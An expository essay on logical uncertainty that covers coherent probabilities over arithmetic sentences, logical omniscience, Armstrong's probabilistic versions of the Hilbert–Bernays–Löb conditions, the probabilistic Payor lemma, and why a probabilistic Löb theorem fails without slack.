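# Logical induction and the derivation principles for logically uncertain reasoners

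## Proofs, coherent probabilities and logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth already follows from what a reasoner knows. For example, a person who knows a formula for π may not know whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. They can find out by doing the calculation, and no observation of the outside world would help.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will print. Someone may know the program but not its input, perhaps because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw. This is empirical uncertainty, and probability theory handles it well, since an observer can look at the coin and apply Bayes' theorem. Or someone may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result. Mathematicians often face this second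 kind of uncertainty and assign sensible probabilities. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N. Whether N is prime is already determined, but before any trial divisions, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, by the prime number theorem. For a thousand-digit number, that is roughly 1 in 2,300.

Presumably, a proof of a statement should make a reasoner certain of it, and confidence in one statement should carry over to whatever provably follows from it. Stating these rules exactly requires the logician's definition of a proof and a way for sentences of arithmetic to refer to proofs and probabilities.

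### Sentences, proofs and codes

Here, a sentence is a formula of arithmetic with no free variables. It is built from numerals, addition, multiplication, equality, the connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ↔ for "if and only if") and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which range over the natural numbers. "There is an x greater than 3" is a sentence, but "x > 3" is not, because its truth depends on x.

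The base theory, T, is a consistent system of axioms whose theorems count as proved. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the basic laws of addition and multiplication together with mathematical induction. The notation T ⊢ A means that A has a finite proof from the axioms of T, and A ⊢ B means that T together with A proves B, which is equivalent to T ⊢ A → B.

Claims about computations are sentences of this kind. Take a program that prints the digits of π, and let D7 be the sentence "the program's 87,653rd output is 7", with D0 to D9 defined similarly. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a complete record of any computation amounts to a proof of its result, with one small piece of arithmetic for each step. T therefore proves whichever of the ten sentences is true and refutes the other nine. If the digit is 7, for example,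 then T ⊢ D7.

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, so they can be about proofs only if proofs are coded as numbers. Kurt Gödel did this in 1931. Each symbol of the language gets its own positive whole number, and a string of symbols with the numbers a, b, c, … gets the code 2^a · 3^b · 5^c · …, with one prime for each place in the string. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so one can recover the string from its code. The code of a sentence A is written ⌜A⌝. A proof is a finite list of sentences and gets a code in the same way. A program can check proofs, and arithmetic can express any routine that a program can carry out, so there is a formula that holds of x and y exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. The sentence □A, read "A is provable", abbreviates "there is an x that codes a proof of the sentence with code ⌜A⌝". The symbol □ is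 the provability predicate.

T ⊢ A is a statement about T, made from outside T, while □A is a sentence in the language of arithmetic that T may or may not prove. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A, because the proof of A is coded by a specific number and T can prove that this number codes a proof of A.

Coding also makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma runs as follows: for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that

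T ⊢ G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

T proves that G is equivalent to F(⌜G⌝), the claim that G has the property F. To see why, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the numeral for n. A program can compute d, so arithmetic can express it. Let m be the code of the formula F(d(x)), and let G be the sentence F(d(m)). G is the result of substituting the numeral for m into the formula with code m, so d(m) = ⌜G⌝. T can prove this equation, and the equivalence follows.

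Applying the lemma with "is not provable" as F gives Gödel's sentence G, which satisfies T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. A consistent T cannot prove G, because a proof of G would give T ⊢ □G, while the equivalence would give T ⊢ ¬□G. PA does not refute G either. If it did, it would also prove □G, which is false, but everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. So some sentences are undecidable, meaning that they have neither a proof nor a refutation, and these are the only sentences an ideal reasoner may be uncertain about.

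Probabilities can enter the language in much the same way. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* formalises probability as a predicate that applies to the code of a sentence and the code of a rational number. Given such a predicate, the diagonal lemma yields a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is less than one half. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities has to account for such sentences.

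### Two definitions of coherence

According to Gaifman and Snir's *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, but he worked with a language fragment that had no quantifiers. The notion now in use comes from Łoś's *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) and Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). *Logical Induction* puts Łoś first, whereas Gaifman and Snir put Gaifman first and describe Łoś's idea as a later variant, perhaps because they had in mind Łoś's 1963 article *Semantic representation of the probability of formulas in formalized theories*.

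Let P give every sentence A a number P(A) between 0 and 1. P is coherent with T if

P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1 whenever T proves that exactly one of A₁, …, Aₙ is true.

The familiar laws of probability follow from applying this single condition to suitable lists. If T ⊢ A, the list containing only A gives P(A) = 1. The list A, ¬A gives P(¬A) = 1 − P(A). For additivity, suppose T proves that A and B are not both true. Then T also proves that exactly one of A, B and ¬(A ∨ B) is true, and that exactly one of A ∨ B and ¬(A ∨ B) is true. The probabilities in each list sum to one, and subtracting the second sum from the first gives P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

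The law that does most of the work in this subject concerns implication. Suppose A ⊢ B. T then proves that exactly one of A, B ∧ ¬A and ¬B is true, and of course that exactly one of B and ¬B is. Hence

P(A) + P(B ∧ ¬A) + P(¬B) = 1 = P(B) + P(¬B),

and so P(B) = P(A) + P(B ∧ ¬A), which is at least P(A). If A ⊢ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Nobody with coherent probabilities can be surer of a statement than of something it provably implies.

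The second definition uses complete consistent extensions of T. Such an extension is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of T and, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. It therefore settles every arithmetical question without contradicting T. T has many such extensions because some sentences are undecidable in T. P is coherent if there is a probability measure over these extensions such that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the probability that a randomly drawn extension contains A.

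One direction of the equivalence is immediate. If T proves that exactly one sentence on a list is true, every answer sheet contains exactly one of them, so their probabilities add up to one. For the other direction, *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* builds a complete theory at random. The procedure lists all sentences as A₁, A₂, A₃, … and decides them one at a time. If C is the conjunction of the choices so far, Aₙ goes on the sheet with probability P(Aₙ ∧ C)/P(C), and otherwise ¬Aₙ does. Any combination of choices that T refutes has probability zero, so with probability one the procedure never makes such a combination. Any inconsistency would show up within finitely many sentences, so the finished sheet is consistent too. The chance that Aₙ ends up on the sheet is the sum of P(Aₙ ∧ C) over all possible earlier choices C, which by additivity is P(Aₙ).

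Yuan states the same theorem in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms of T hold. A coherent P is a probability measure over models, and P(A) is the probability that A is true in a randomly chosen one. PA has many models besides the ordinary natural numbers, and a coherent reasoner who accepts PA may be unsure which one is right. In the extreme case, a single model has all the probability, and every sentence gets 0 or 1. Scott and Krauss (1966) accordingly describe ordinary logic as a special case of probability logic.

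Gaifman and Snir's own definition is stricter about arithmetic than coherence with T. Their possible worlds differ only in empirical matters, such as whether the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads, and all share the standard natural numbers. A purely arithmetical sentence therefore gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, including when PA can neither prove nor refute it. Even coherence with T is far too strict for any reasoner that has to calculate its probabilities.

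### Logical omniscience

Suppose again that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. T proves D7, so it also proves that if 1 + 1 = 2 then D7. By the law for implication, P(D7) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. A coherent reasoner is therefore as sure of the digit as of the sum. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, meaning certainty of every logical consequence of what one accepts. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

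The natural opinion about the digit, which gives probability one tenth to each of D0, …, D9, fails this standard. It satisfies the requirement for the list of all ten sentences, since the probabilities sum to one, but not for the list whose only member is D7. T proves that exactly one sentence on that list is true, so coherence requires P(D7) = 1. But anyone who knows that this list qualifies, and that the list containing only D3 does not, already knows the digit.

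The classical defence of coherence does not help here. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. If the person above sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if D7 is true, a bookie who has run the program will buy it and make ninety cents without risk. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, the bookie needs only a logical fact that the seller does not have. The loss is real, but it is hard to see it as a sign of bad reasoning, because the bookie just had more computing time.

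The most obvious rule for connecting belief with proof is to give probability one to whatever T proves. This adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because it is part of the definition of coherence, but a reasoner with limited time cannot follow it, because some theorems have no proof short enough to find. In fact, no computable distribution is coherent with PA. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge somebody could reach by thinking forever.

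Conditioning on a sentence B replaces P(A) with P(A ∧ B)/P(B). Yuan observes that a coherent reasoner who accepts PA learns something when she conditions on the consistency of PA, since this rules out the models in which PA is inconsistent. But if B is a theorem, P(B) is already 1, so P(A ∧ B) equals P(A) and conditioning on B changes nothing. Coherent probabilities therefore cannot represent how a mathematician's beliefs change when she finishes a long proof.

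### Coherence that a truth table can check

A natural weaker requirement is that the laws of probability hold only where one can check that they apply. A distribution is propositionally coherent if its probabilities sum to one over every list of sentences for which a truth table shows that exactly one is true. To build truth tables for arithmetic, *Logical Induction* treats each sentence as a combination, by "not", "and", "or" and so on, of prime sentences, which are the ones that begin with a quantifier or have no connectives. The table treats each prime sentence as a single letter, true or false, and ignores its inner structure.

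The digits of π show how much weaker propositional coherence is than coherence with T. Written out in full, D7 and D3 each begin with a quantifier (D7 is "there is a number that codes a run of the program whose 87,653rd output is 7"), so both are prime. A propositionally coherent reasoner must give D7 and ¬D7 probabilities that sum to one, but it may give D7 and D3 a probability of 0.9 each, because in a truth table they are two unrelated letters, p and q. It must then give a probability of at least 0.8 to D7 ∧ D3, the claim that the program's 87,653rd output is both 7 and 3. Coherence with T excludes this, because T proves that D7 and D3 are not both true, so their probabilities may sum to at most one.

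The two conditions are closer than they appear in the example. One can set up PA, with the general laws of quantifiers among its axioms, so that modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) is the only rule of inference. A proof of D7 then uses finitely many axioms X₁, …, Xₖ, and a truth table is enough to verify that X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₖ → D7. If each of these axioms has probability one, so does their conjunction, and propositional coherence then forces P(D7) = 1. A propositionally coherent reasoner who is certain of every axiom is therefore coherent with T and logically omniscient. A reasoner who is unsure of the digit must either doubt an axiom used in the proof or violate propositional coherence.

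Some requirement must therefore be relaxed, and limited deduction is only half of the difficulty. Sentences in a reasoner's language can also describe its own probabilities, and it may be as ignorant of these as of a distant digit of π. The diagonal lemma adds sentences whose truth depends on the probability the reasoner assigns to them. The derivation principles are three conditions on belief, modelled on laws that □ obeys. They require a reasoner to be certain of what T proves, to know its own confidence, and to carry confidence through modus ponens. One might expect an omniscient reasoner with perfect self-knowledge to satisfy all three easily. The question is how far a reasoner can still satisfy them when its deductions are unfinished, or when it knows its own probabilities only approximately.

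## The three derivation principles

Logicians call the laws of □ behind the derivation principles the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. They describe what a theory such as PA can prove about its own proofs, and they hold for all sentences A and B:

1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
2. T ⊢ □A → □□A.
3. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced conditions of this kind in 1939 for the first detailed proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Kurahashi (2020), in *A Note on Derivability Conditions*, credits them with conditions 1 and 3 and Martin Löb with condition 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits Löb with the whole list, as a modification of Hilbert and Bernays's more complicated one.

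### Why PA satisfies the classical conditions

By condition 1, if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. As before, the proof in T works by checking the code of the original proof. The condition applies only to theorems. The stronger claim that T ⊢ A → □A for every sentence A is false, and Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample. Since T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, a proof of G → □G would give a refutation of G, and PA does not refute G.

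Condition 3 is that T can prove that provability is closed under modus ponens. Suppose x codes a proof of A → B and y codes a proof of A. Writing one proof after the other and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. A simple calculation gives the code of this proof from x and y, and PA can prove that the calculation always works.

Condition 2 says that T can prove that if A has a proof, then "A is provable" has a proof too. This is condition 1 expressed as a single statement inside T, and it takes the most work to establish. The sentence □A is Σ1, which means it has the form "there is a number that passes a certain mechanical check". If some number passes the check, a record of the check is a proof that it passes. PA can prove this for an arbitrary number, by induction on the steps of the check, so PA ⊢ S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. As Kurahashi notes, condition 2 is the special case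 in which S is □A. Condition 2 therefore depends on a proof being a finite object that one can check.

### The probabilistic versions

The sentence □_a A says that the probability of A is at least 1 − a, so a is the largest doubt about A that the sentence permits. In April 2013, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the following principles, in which a, b and c stand for positive numbers that may be as small as one likes:

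1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □_a A.
2. ⊢ □_a A → □_c □_(a+b) A.
3. ⊢ □_a(A → B) → (□_b A → □_(a+b) B).

The first principle is certainty of what is proved. If T proves D7, for example, the principle gives ⊢ P(D7) ≥ 0.99, ⊢ P(D7) ≥ 0.999999 and so on.

The second principle is knowledge of one's own confidence, and it has two error terms, b and c. With a = 0.10, b = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the principle means that if the reasoner gives A a probability of at least 0.90, it gives probability at least 0.999 to the claim that its probability for A is at least 0.89. The first error term allows for error in the probability that the reasoner attributes to itself, and the second allows for doubt about that attribution. The term b cannot be zero because of Löb's theorem.

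The third principle is closure under modus ponens. The conclusion's index is the sum of the premises' indices, so doubts about the premises add up. If A → B has probability at least 0.95 (a = 0.05) and A has probability at least 0.90 (b = 0.10), then B has probability at least 0.85.

### The modus ponens bound

This figure follows from coherence. A → B is false only if A is true and B is false, so P(A → B) = 1 − P(A ∧ ¬B). By additivity, P(A) = P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B). Adding the two equations gives

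P(A) + P(A → B) = 1 + P(A ∧ B).

B is at least as probable as A ∧ B, and therefore

P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A → B) − 1.

If the premises have probabilities of at least 1 − b and 1 − a, the right-hand side is at least 1 − a − b. Each step uses only relations checkable with a truth table, so the bound holds for any propositionally coherent reasoner, including one who does not know the digits of π.

No better bound is possible in general. If A ∧ B has probability 0.85, A ∧ ¬B has 0.05 and ¬A ∧ ¬B has 0.10, then P(A) is 0.90, P(A → B) is 0.95, and P(B) is exactly 0.85.

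The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* uses the name "uncertainty propagation" for the study of how doubt about premises affects a conclusion. Small doubts about many premises can add up until the bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion. A reasoner who gives each of D0, …, D9 probability 0.1 gives each of the denials ¬D0, …, ¬D9 probability 0.9. The ten doubts of 0.1 add up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the conjunction of the denials. This is correct, because the conjunction is true only if the digit is none of the ten digits, which is impossible.

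For the same reason, modus ponens may not preserve belief if we define belief as probability above a fixed threshold. Abram Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that if A → B and A both have probability above c, B is only guaranteed to have probability above 2c − 1. With c = 0.9, this bound is 0.8, which is too low to guarantee belief in B.

Armstrong's explanation of the third principle contains a slip. He reads □_a(A → B) as meaning that P(B given A), the conditional probability P(A ∧ B)/P(A), is at least 1 − a. But P(A → B) is 1 − P(A ∧ ¬B), whereas P(B given A) is 1 − P(A ∧ ¬B)/P(A). The conditional probability can be much lower when A is improbable. Let A be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3 and B the statement that the next digit is a 3, and suppose the reasoner treats the two digits as independent and each of the ten values as equally likely. Then P(B given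 A) is 0.1, but P(A → B) is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, which is high only because A is probably false.

The reading comes from a companion note, *Logic in the language of probability*, which rewrites A → B as P(B given A) = 1 to express classical logic in probabilistic notation. This is harmless at probability one because, as long as P(A) is above zero, P(A → B) = 1 and P(B given A) = 1 both mean that A ∧ ¬B has probability zero. It causes problems only below one, where P(A → B) and P(B given A) can differ.

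The third principle still holds after the correction. If P(B given A) is at least 0.95 and P(A) is at least 0.90, then P(B) is at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is slightly higher than the principle's bound. But this product rule fails for implications, because the distribution described above gives B a probability of only 0.85.

### Obeying a rule and being certain that one obeys it

So far, the bound is a fact about P that someone establishes from outside the reasoner. The third principle also requires the reasoner to be certain that it obeys the bound, which is expressed in the reasoner's own language by the sentence □_a(A → B) → (□_b A → □_(a+b) B).

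A coherent reasoner need not have this certainty. Suppose the language contains a symbol for P but T is just PA, with no axioms about the symbol. Then the symbol can stand for any function without contradicting T. A coherent distribution can give positive probability to models in which the symbol stands for a function that assigns 1 to A and to A → B but 0 to B. The probabilities that the distribution itself assigns to these sentences still satisfy the bound.

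One remedy is to add the laws of probability to T as statements about the symbol. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* considers four laws: theorems have probability one, refutable sentences have probability zero, a provable implication never lowers probability, and P(A) + P(B) = P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∨ B). With these laws added, T proves the modus ponens bound. The conjunction of A and A → B is equivalent to A ∧ B, and their disjunction is a tautology, so the last law gives P(A) + P(A → B) = P(A ∧ B) + 1, as before.

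Demski distinguishes between a reasoner's knowledge of the values of its probabilities, for instance that P(A) lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and its knowledge of the rules those probabilities follow. He leaves open whether the four laws are consistent with the approximate knowledge of values that other work had shown to be possible. Which distributions satisfy the principles depends on how the two kinds of knowledge interact.

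The symbol ⊢ is also confusing, because Armstrong uses it for both "the system proves" and "the system gives probability one". If T proves A, then P(A) = 1 for any coherent distribution P, but the converse fails. For example, a distribution that puts all its probability on the ordinary natural numbers gives probability one to every true sentence of arithmetic, including Gödel's sentence G, which T does not prove.

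Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, treats the two readings as equivalent for reasoners with approximate self-knowledge. Demski objects with an example that affects all such reasoners, not just those with unusually opinionated distributions. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "P(L) < 1". Consider a reasoner who is certain of every strict rational bound that its probabilities satisfy. If P(L) were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that P(L) < 0.8, and hence certain of L, so P(L) would be 1, a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(L) is 1 and L is false. The reasoner is therefore certain of a falsehood, and if the theorems of T are true, T does not prove L. Kumar has since added a note calling the framing of his post somewhat confused.

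The first principle has two versions. In the first version, if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □_a A. In the second, if P(A) = 1, then P(□_a A) = 1. Neither implies the other, since the second applies to more sentences but establishes only that □_a A is certain, not that T proves it. For a coherent distribution, both imply that if T ⊢ A, then P(□_a A) = 1. It is safest to use ⊢ only for proof and to write P(A) = 1 for certainty.

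Armstrong intends a separate statement for each choice of positive numbers a, b and c, so the words "for every" do not occur in the statements themselves. A theory can prove every instance of a general claim without proving the claim. PA proves, for each number n, that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, but by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove that no number codes one. Similarly, a reasoner may be certain that P(A) ≥ 1 − a − b for each positive b separately without being certain that it holds for all positive b at once. The general claim is equivalent to P(A) ≥ 1 − a, so putting "for every b" inside the belief would remove the slack b from the second principle.

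### The monotonicity rule

In many applications of the third principle, the implication is a theorem. A simpler rule then does better:

If T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ P(A) ≤ P(B).

The monotonicity rule is the internal form of the coherence law for implication. If T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ □_a A → □_a B, with the same index on both sides. The first and third principles together almost yield this, since a proof of A → B gives T ⊢ □_e(A → B) for every e > 0 and hence T ⊢ □_a A → □_(a+e) B. The monotonicity rule removes the small loss e, so it can replace the third principle when T proves the implication, but it does not apply to implications that are only probable.

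For provability, the corresponding rule is that if T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ □A → □B. According to Kurahashi, this was the first of Hilbert and Bernays's own conditions, and it is weaker than condition 3. Only condition 3 combines separate premises. Since (A → B) ∧ A provably implies B, monotonicity lets a reasoner go from believing that conjunction to believing B. It does not let the reasoner go from believing A → B and A separately to believing their conjunction, which is the step where probability goes down.

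Kurahashi shows that the missing step affects the second incompleteness theorem. If □ satisfies conditions 1 and 2 and the monotonicity rule, a consistent T cannot prove that □ never holds of both a sentence and its negation. But for some such predicates, T does prove ¬□(0 ≠ 0). Condition 3 would rule this out, because □A and □¬A would together imply □(0 ≠ 0). Similarly, if "believed" means having probability of at least 0.4, a reasoner can believe that a coin landed heads and also believe that it did not, without believing the contradiction.

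Monotonicity is still enough for some substantial results. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* uses it to prove the following, for a fixed a strictly between 0 and 1: if T ⊢ □_a(□_a A → A) → A, then T ⊢ A. The sentence □_a A → A says that if the reasoner is confident of A, then A is true. Demski later called belief in this sentence "trust", in *Comparing Payor and Loeb*. The lemma thus says that if T proves that trust regarding A makes A true, then T proves A. The proof has six steps:

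1. T ⊢ A → (□_a A → A), by a truth table.
2. T ⊢ □_a A → □_a(□_a A → A), from step 1 by monotonicity.
3. T ⊢ □_a(□_a A → A) → A, by assumption.
4. T ⊢ □_a A → A, from steps 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □_a(□_a A → A), from step 4 by the first principle.
6. T ⊢ A, from steps 3 and 5.

The index a never changes in the proof. If step 2 had used the third principle, a would have grown, and the assumption in step 3 would no longer have applied. The proof does not use the second principle.

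Kumar tries to derive the monotonicity rule and the first principle from approximate self-knowledge. If ⊢ means probability one throughout, his argument for the first principle works, since a reasoner with P(A) = 1 is certain that P(A) > 1 − a. In his argument for monotonicity, he overlooks the case in which P(A) lies exactly on the threshold. A reasoner who knows only strict bounds may then be unsure which side of it P(A) falls on.

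### Should a good reasoner obey them?

The case for the third principle is the clearest. Suppose someone gives A probability 0.90 and A → B probability 0.95, but gives B only 0.60. A bookie can buy from them, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if B is true, and sell them similar tickets on A and A → B for 90 and 95 cents. The bookie collects a net $1.25 up front and owes at most $1 net when the tickets pay out, so the person is sure to lose at least 25 cents. The bookie needs only a truth table to find these bets, unlike the earlier bookie, who had computed a digit of π. It is reasonable to fault someone who is considering all three sentences and still accepts the bets.

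Demanding the same for all sentences at once is less reasonable. With a = b = 0, the third principle extends certainty from the axioms to everything provable from them, which again leads to logical omniscience. We can only expect a limited reasoner to respect the bound among sentences it has compared.

The first principle is too demanding for a limited reasoner because it requires near-certainty about theorems whose proofs nobody has found, and also certainty that one has this near-certainty. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* sets out an argument that this sort of difficulty is a reason not to use logic, because we cannot recognise all the consequences of our beliefs, but does not accept the conclusion. A more modest response is to apply the principle only to theorems that the reasoner has already proved, or to require near-certainty about the others only eventually.

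The second principle is the hardest to justify. The classical condition holds because anyone can check a proof, so a proof of A leads to a proof that A is provable. A probability of 0.9 comes with nothing comparable to check. The similarity between the formulas also gives the principle little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that comparing provability with knowledge is apparently misguided, because the two obey different laws. For example, knowing A implies that A is true, but T does not in general prove □A → A.

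Everyday experience also gives reason to doubt that people who are confident in a claim always know how confident they are. A student may bet on a half-remembered theorem as if it were 90% likely to be correct but, when asked, have little idea how confident they are.

This doubt remains even if the slack b can be made arbitrarily small. One can apply the second principle to its own conclusions, using the monotonicity rule to carry each new step inside the earlier beliefs. Starting from a probability of 0.90 for A, one can choose b = 0.005 for the first level of self-knowledge, 0.0025 for the next and so on, which keeps the total loss below 0.01. The reasoner must then be nearly certain that it is nearly certain, and so on for any number of levels, that the probability of A is at least 0.89. With a fixed margin of 0.01 per level, the innermost claim after ninety levels is only that the probability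 is at least zero. A fixed margin seems closer to what one could expect of a person. The second principle therefore suits an idealised reasoner with arbitrarily precise access to its own probabilities, and even this reasoner needs a positive b.

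## Löb's theorem and the need for slack

The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence G, which T proves equivalent to ¬□G, is undecidable in PA, and Henkin wanted to know whether H is undecidable as well. Martin Löb answered him in 1955, in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*: T proves H. The general result behind the answer is Löb's theorem:

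If T ⊢ □Q → Q, then T ⊢ Q.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition because □H → H is one half of its defining equivalence.

### The classical proof

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → Q), so L is equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then Q". The proof uses all three Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, which are the classical forms of the three derivation principles.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → Q), by the choice of L.
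2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → Q)), from step 1 by condition 1 (theorems are provably provable).
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → Q), from step 2 by condition 3 (modus ponens).
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □Q), from step 3 by condition 3.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by condition 2 (what is provable is provably provable).
6. T ⊢ □L → □Q, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → Q, from step 6 and the assumption □Q → Q.
8. T ⊢ L, from step 7 by the choice of L.
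9. T ⊢ □L, from step 8 by condition 1.
10. T ⊢ Q, from steps 7 and 9.

Step 8 works because L is equivalent to exactly the sentence proved in step 7. The probabilistic version of the proof fails at this step.

None of the ten steps depends on □ meaning provability. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies the three conditions. So it also holds for any notion of belief that satisfies them.

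### What the theorem means for self-trust

The sentence □Q → Q means that if T proves Q, then Q is true. When T is PA, every sentence of this form is true, because PA proves only truths about the natural numbers. But PA can prove such a sentence only if it already proves Q, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the trivial case.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If T proved the seemingly harmless statement that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof in T, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

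Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which Q is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the claim that T is consistent. If T proved that claim, T would prove 0 = 1.

The same restriction applies to a system deciding whether to rely on a copy of itself. Suppose the copy reports that it has proved Q but does not send the proof. To conclude Q, the system needs □Q → Q, which it can prove only for sentences it could prove anyway. It can rely on a weaker system, though. For example, given any fixed finite set of its own axioms, PA proves that if Q follows from those axioms, then Q.

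### Where the probabilistic proof stalls

For a number a between 0 and 1, the probabilistic analogue of Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ □_a Q → Q, then T ⊢ Q.

With a = 0.10, the assumption is that T proves "if the probability of Q is at least 0.90, then Q". Armstrong tried to prove the analogue by following the classical argument and tracking the errors. Let b be a positive number smaller than a, and let L satisfy T ⊢ L ↔ (□_b L → Q). Let c, d, e and f be positive numbers whose values are chosen during the argument.

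1. T ⊢ □_c(L → (□_b L → Q)), by the first principle.
2. T ⊢ □_d L → □_(c+d)(□_b L → Q), from step 1 by the third principle.
3. T ⊢ □_d L → (□_e □_b L → □_(c+d+e) Q), from step 2 by the third principle.
4. T ⊢ □_d L → □_e □_(d+f) L, by the second principle with slack f.
5. T ⊢ □_d L → □_(c+d+e) Q, from steps 3 and 4, provided that d + f = b.
6. T ⊢ □_d L → Q, from step 5 and the assumption, provided that c + d + e = a.

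The next step should be T ⊢ L, which requires T ⊢ □_b L → Q. Step 6 gives only T ⊢ □_d L → Q, where d = b − f. For example, let a = 0.10, b = 0.05, c = 0.01, d = 0.04, e = 0.05 and f = 0.01, which satisfies both provisos. Step 6 is then "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then Q", but L is equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q". The proof does not cover the case where P(L) = 0.955. A smaller f narrows this gap but does not close it.

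The errors c and e don't cause this problem, because they fit into the difference between a and b. Only f changes the threshold for L, which the definition of L has already fixed at b.

If the second principle held with f = 0, one could finish the proof by setting d = b. Step 6 would become T ⊢ □_b L → Q, so T ⊢ L. The first principle would then give T ⊢ □_b L, and Q would follow by modus ponens. Armstrong instead justifies the final step to Q by the third principle and step 2. This also works, but it first gives only T ⊢ □_a Q, so the assumption □_a Q → Q has to be used a second time to reach Q.

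So the analogue of Löb's theorem is true if the second principle has no slack. With slack, this proof fails. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that another proof might still succeed, but Armstrong's counterexample rules that out for most systems of interest.

### A contradiction that meets the condition

Suppose T proves P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 for every sentence A. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and let b be any number below 1. T proves ¬F, so by the first principle T proves P(¬F) ≥ 1 − e for every positive e, and therefore P(F) ≤ e. Choose e smaller than 1 − b. T then proves that P(F) is below 1 − b, which is to say that □_b F is false. A false statement implies anything, so

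T ⊢ □_b F → F.

This is the assumption of the analogue with F as Q, so if the analogue were true, T would prove a contradiction. A consistent T that proves that the probabilities of A and ¬A sum to one is therefore a counterexample for every b below 1. Armstrong adds that it is enough for T to prove that the sums are arbitrarily close to one.

The classical theorem does not lead to the same problem because T cannot prove ¬□F, the claim of its own consistency. The probabilistic case differs because of the law P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. The corresponding law for provability would be that T proves exactly one of A and ¬A, which includes the claim that T never proves both. A theory that proves P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 for its own probabilities therefore proves something about its beliefs that PA cannot prove about its own proofs.

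Armstrong saw one remaining possibility, a theorem that assumes T ⊢ P(Q) > 0 → Q. The counterexample does not cover this case, because the first principle gives only P(F) ≤ e for each positive e, not P(F) = 0. He thought such a theorem would be harmless, since hardly any sentence has probability exactly zero. The theorem also fails if T has the law that refutable sentences have probability zero, one of the four laws considered in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. T then proves P(F) = 0, and hence P(F) > 0 → F.

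### Why the slack cannot be zero

Together, the two results imply that no consistent T can satisfy the first and third principles, satisfy the second with no slack, and prove that the probabilities of A and ¬A sum to one. If T had all of these properties, the completed proof would establish the analogue, and the counterexample would turn this into a proof of F. Armstrong states this corollary without mentioning the first and third principles, but the completed proof uses both.

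A direct argument shows the problem more clearly. If Q is the contradiction F, then □_b L → F is just ¬□_b L. With b = 0.1, L is equivalent to "P(L) < 0.9". Suppose, inside T, that P(L) ≥ 0.9. Without slack, the reasoner is nearly certain that P(L) ≥ 0.9, and so nearly certain of ¬L. Then P(L) is close to zero, contradicting the supposition, so T proves P(L) < 0.9. This is equivalent to L, so T also proves L. By the first principle, T then proves P(L) ≥ 0.99, which contradicts P(L) < 0.9.

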